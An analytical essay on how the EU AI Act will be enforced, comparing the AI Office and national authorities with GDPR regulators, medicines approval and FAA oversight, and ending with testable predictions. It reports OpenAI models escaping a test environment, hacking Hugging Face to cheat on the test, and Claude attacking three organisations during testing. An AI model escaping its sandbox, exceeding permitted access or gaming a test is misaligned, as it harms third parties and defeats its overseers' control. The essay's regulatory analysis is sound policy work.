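Germany's Federal Network Agency has since taken on the central role in implementing the AI Act under a new law, according to its announcement *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026). Denmark's position is less clear. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that the country still had no national supervisor, although a Danish law had named three authorities a year earlier. That law may not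 cover all the rules that now apply.

Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, counted 72 regulatory bodies in 30 European countries, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. The database includes bodies in Austria and Belgium that the Future of Life Institute did not consider appointed, so its total does not necessarily show more progress than the June count. Two thirds of the countries spread enforcement across existing regulators.

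When choosing who will oversee AI, governments have often passed over the authorities that know most about automated decisions. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency rather than the Garante, which inspected Foodinho and blocked ChatGPT. Hungary chose a minister, and Germany chose the Federal Network Agency despite the Hamburg authority's objections. Luxembourg is the clearest exception, since its draft law would make the data protection authority the main market surveillance authority. Under a Dutch draft, the authority that fined Uber would share the coordinating role with the inspectorate for digital infrastructure.

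### Staff in Brussels, laws in America and tests in Britain

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a figure of 36, probably for the same safety team. By Soares's count, the two teams together had 72 people, as many as Austria's data protection authority had in 2024, including interns.

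The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for 2027, subject to the EU budget. It has also advertised 40 contract positions in two of the AI Office's units, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The two figures may count some of the same jobs. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with a reporting deadline of 72 hours. Its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Both laws depend largely on what developers disclose about themselves.

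Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has the opposite strengths. Its staff test advanced models, sometimes before release, but it relies on companies for access and cannot fine them or stop a release.

### Two laboratories whose models got out

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the test. Anthropic said its model Claude had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

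The OpenAI incident became public days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

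In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

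That would be five or six months after OpenAI's disclosure. Ireland's data protection authority opened its LinkedIn inquiry only 12 weeks after the complaint but took more than six years to finish it, so opening an inquiry quickly does not reliably indicate a short case.

The Commission may also lack jurisdiction, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. A similar dispute over Clearview AI in Britain took more than three years.

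### Pessimists, optimists and sceptics

Pessimists can point out that data protection authorities usually acted after the harm, took years over difficult cases and had few technical staff. The same approach would do worse with advanced AI, which changes within months and could cause irreversible harm. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, has made a similar criticism of the Commission, which houses the AI Office. He said that the Commission's working methods do not suit such fast-changing technology and that enforcement of the AI Act is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

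*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act. The two accounts may therefore refer to different moments, but in both the regulator learned of the attack from the company.

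One reason for less pessimism is that authorities sometimes acted quickly, even though they were slow to reach final decisions. Italy blocked ChatGPT ten days after a data leak, and Meta paused its AI training eight days after the first complaints. Much of the delay also had ordinary causes. The LinkedIn case waited about five years for the Irish authority's next step, and an office with fewer cases might have acted sooner. The AI Act lets people complain but doesn't give them the GDPR's right to go to court if the authority ignores their complaint, so the AI Office should find it easier to put serious cases first.

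The Uber fine gives some reason for optimism. For eight years authorities imposed few and mostly small fines under Article 22, and then one decision cost Uber nearly €825 million. Regulators can therefore use a power forcefully long after people have dismissed it. Mätzler, who analysed the AI Office's first requests, is also fairly optimistic about the office's intentions. He thinks it now expects companies to have used the grace period to prepare their documents. But he represents such companies, so he has a commercial reason to tell them to take the office seriously.

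But the Uber decision is a modest precedent. It came eight years and almost three months after the GDPR took effect, and an equally long wait under the AI Office's new powers would end in October 2034. Uber had already stopped the practice, its appeal is still pending, and the case did not test how much human involvement is enough. Experience also stays with the people who gained it, so although Italy's inspectors learned a great deal from Foodinho, the cybersecurity agency did not.

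The decision also counts against a claim by Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, who told Soares that the office's conduct in its first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for a long time. Nothing in the first months of the GDPR pointed to the Uber fine. She may still be right about companies, which have to decide now how much to spend on compliance and can only go by what the office has done so far.

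Touzet's work also supports the sceptics, who doubt that the two kinds of oversight are comparable. She wants the AI Office to concentrate its few staff on the small number of companies with the most capable models. A data protection authority can't do this, because it must respond to complaints from thousands of people about all kinds of organisations. The sceptics can add that the AI Office has no lead authority to wait for. A company can't change its regulator by moving its headquarters, so the AI Office could not make the mistake that lost Italy its ChatGPT fine.

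This is a good argument about developers, but it applies much less to the banks, employers and benefits agencies that use their models. National authorities will have to find bad practice among many thousands of these organisations, and they will face much the same problems that data protection authorities have had.

### Comparing the two jobs

A regulator with few firms to supervise can look for problems by questioning each one. If ten companies made the most capable models, the AI Office's 72 compliance and safety staff would amount to about seven per company, enough to question all of them every year. No data protection authority can do that with every lender and employer in its country. The record of missed breaches is therefore weak evidence of how the AI Office will supervise those ten companies, but much stronger evidence of how national authorities will supervise high-risk uses. The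 office could still easily miss a model that a company runs only internally.

The record should worry the AI Office most on access to systems. Data protection authorities already had the power to enter premises and examine equipment, yet in most cases they relied on what the company told them. The AI Office can likewise demand access to a model and evaluate it, mainly when documents are not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain warn that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check them, for instance on how much computing power a company used. Britain's institute shows that a government can hire people who test models, but no regulator has shown that it can test the models of a company that resists and then defend the results in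 court.

Some of the evidence a regulator needs will be familiar. If the Commission accused a developer of failing to assess the risk that a model might escape from a test, it would first ask for the assessment the company made before the test. If there was none, the Commission could win without running the model, just as Italy's authority relied on the dates of OpenAI's drafts. If the company had rated the risk as low, the Commission would have to show that this was unreasonable given what the company knew, which takes people who understand how to contain a model. If the assessment was sound and the company followed it, the escape alone might not prove a breach. The record suggests that regulators can handle a missing assessment, but it contains hardly any evidence about the other two situations.

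Models will probably change faster than the scoring software in the earlier cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were natural examples when Marcelin described the AI Act in March 2026, but OpenAI and Google have since released successors to both. If a developer releases a new flagship model every four months, an investigation as long as Italy's 19-month ChatGPT case will span four or five models, and one as long as the LinkedIn case will span about 19 models. The record of slow decisions does apply to more capable AI, and the consequences would be worse. The AI Office can reduce the effect of delays by investigating how a company tests and secures its models, since the company may use the same procedure for many versions.

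Automated decisions can also cause irreversible harm. Dutch parents who lost their homes because of false fraud accusations could not get those years back. But an authority could usually stop the practice before it reached everyone, and a late decision still protected future applicants. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, or copies itself to computers that its developer does not control, a fine four years later protects nobody from that event. The more relevant precedents are therefore the minority of GDPR cases in which authorities acted before launch, such as Austria's ban on jobseeker scoring and the pause in Meta's AI training. Both interventions worked quickly, but the organisations obeyed at once, and neither authority had to prove that a disaster was likely.

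The AI Office's power to order a company to withdraw a model from the market may not help either, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. The office would need to know about dangerous tests in advance and be able to restrict them, and the research exemption makes that difficult.

Data protection authorities and the AI Office differ most in their political backing. Data protection authorities are independent by law, and governments can influence them mainly through budgets and appointments. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates trade deals and promotes European AI. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. A *New York Times* investigation that Uuk summarises found that Commission President von der Leyen and her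 commissioners had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, partly because of the economic and geopolitical downsides.

The GDPR record is little help in predicting how the Commission will behave under this kind of pressure, and the Commission's own record under other digital laws is a better guide. For example, Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act over Grok's sexualised images. The outcome should be better evidence of the Commission's willingness to penalise an American AI company than another fine from Ireland's data protection regulator would be.

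### What approval and on-site inspectors change

Companies must bring new drugs to medicines regulators, so the regulators do not have to search for them. To sell most new types of medicine throughout the EU, a company needs approval based on trials of safety and effectiveness. Experts at the European Medicines Agency have up to 210 days to assess the evidence, excluding the time the company takes to answer questions.

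Requiring approval before sale reverses the incentives in the GDPR cases. Meta can earn money by delaying payment of a fine, but a drug company that answers the regulator slowly delays its own sales. The company also has to produce the test results itself. In the loan example, the bank would have to show that its model treated men and women fairly before using it to refuse anyone a loan.

The AI Act adopts only part of this approach. Independent bodies must assess some biometric systems and some AI in products that already need outside checks. Providers of credit-scoring and recruitment systems carry out the assessment themselves. General-purpose models need no approval before release.

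Requiring approval makes people wait longer for useful products, and trials still miss rare problems. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including a case. Regulators therefore keep monitoring a drug after approving it. Even before approval, a company needs their permission to test a new drug on people. That requirement is the part of medicines law most relevant to the Hugging Face attack, which approval before release would not have prevented.

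The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a regulator's approval process can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees carry out checks on its behalf. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing made flight-control software much more powerful without properly informing key FAA officials. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The FAA had relied on an incomplete description from the company, as data protection authorities often do.

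After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories and limited how many 737s it could build each month. Inspectors on site can talk to engineers, see work that nobody has written up, and ask questions without waiting for a complaint. The production limit gave Boeing a strong reason to fix what the inspectors found. Inspectors who spend years in one factory may start to see things as the company does, which is a reason to rotate them.

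Placing two permanent inspectors at each of the ten imagined developers would take 20 people, over a quarter of the AI Office's compliance and safety staff, which is expensive but possible. Doing the same for thousands of lenders would take more people than all of Europe's data protection authorities could spare. Random inspections and good records are more realistic for lenders.

### Predictions to check

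If the GDPR record is a good guide to oversight under the AI Act, several things should happen in the next few years.

| Question | What the record suggests | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| When will the Commission issue a final decision on the incidents of summer 2026? | Between February 2028 and December 2032 | A reasoned decision by the end of 2027 |
| What will the first fine against a model provider rest on? | Missing documents, late reports or a poor risk assessment | Results of the AI Office's own tests |
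| How many national cases on high-risk systems will begin without a complaint or other outside prompt? | At most a quarter | More than half |
| What will happen to the first fine above €100 million? | An appeal, with no final ruling for at least a year | Acceptance, or a final ruling within a year |

The dates in the first prediction come from adding the lengths of two earlier cases to July 2026. Italy's authority decided the ChatGPT case 19 months after the data leak, and Ireland's took almost six years and five months to decide its LinkedIn case. Both were against large companies, so they are a better comparison than the average complaint, but two cases give only a rough range.

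The Commission could also close the matter early by making a company's promises legally binding. That outcome should count separately from a decision on whether the company broke the law. Ireland's authority obtained promises from X within days, but its inquiry into Grok's training is still open.

The prediction of a quarter comes from the eight credit and public-sector cases described earlier. The authority acted first in two of them, and one of those followed public criticism, so a quarter may be too high. The European total of about one own-initiative investigation for every 28 complaints would suggest a much lower share, but it includes many minor disputes. A fair count could take the first 20 formal national cases under the high-risk rules and record who first noticed the problem in each. These rules apply only from December 2027, so a useful answer is unlikely before 2029.

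For the AI Office, the number of complaints matters less than whether it acts before an incident, as Touzet urged regulators to do. A simple test is to count how many of the office's first five formal investigations concern a risk that had not yet caused visible harm. The GDPR record suggests at most one would. Three or more would be good evidence that a regulator works differently when it has few companies to watch and staff who can test their models.
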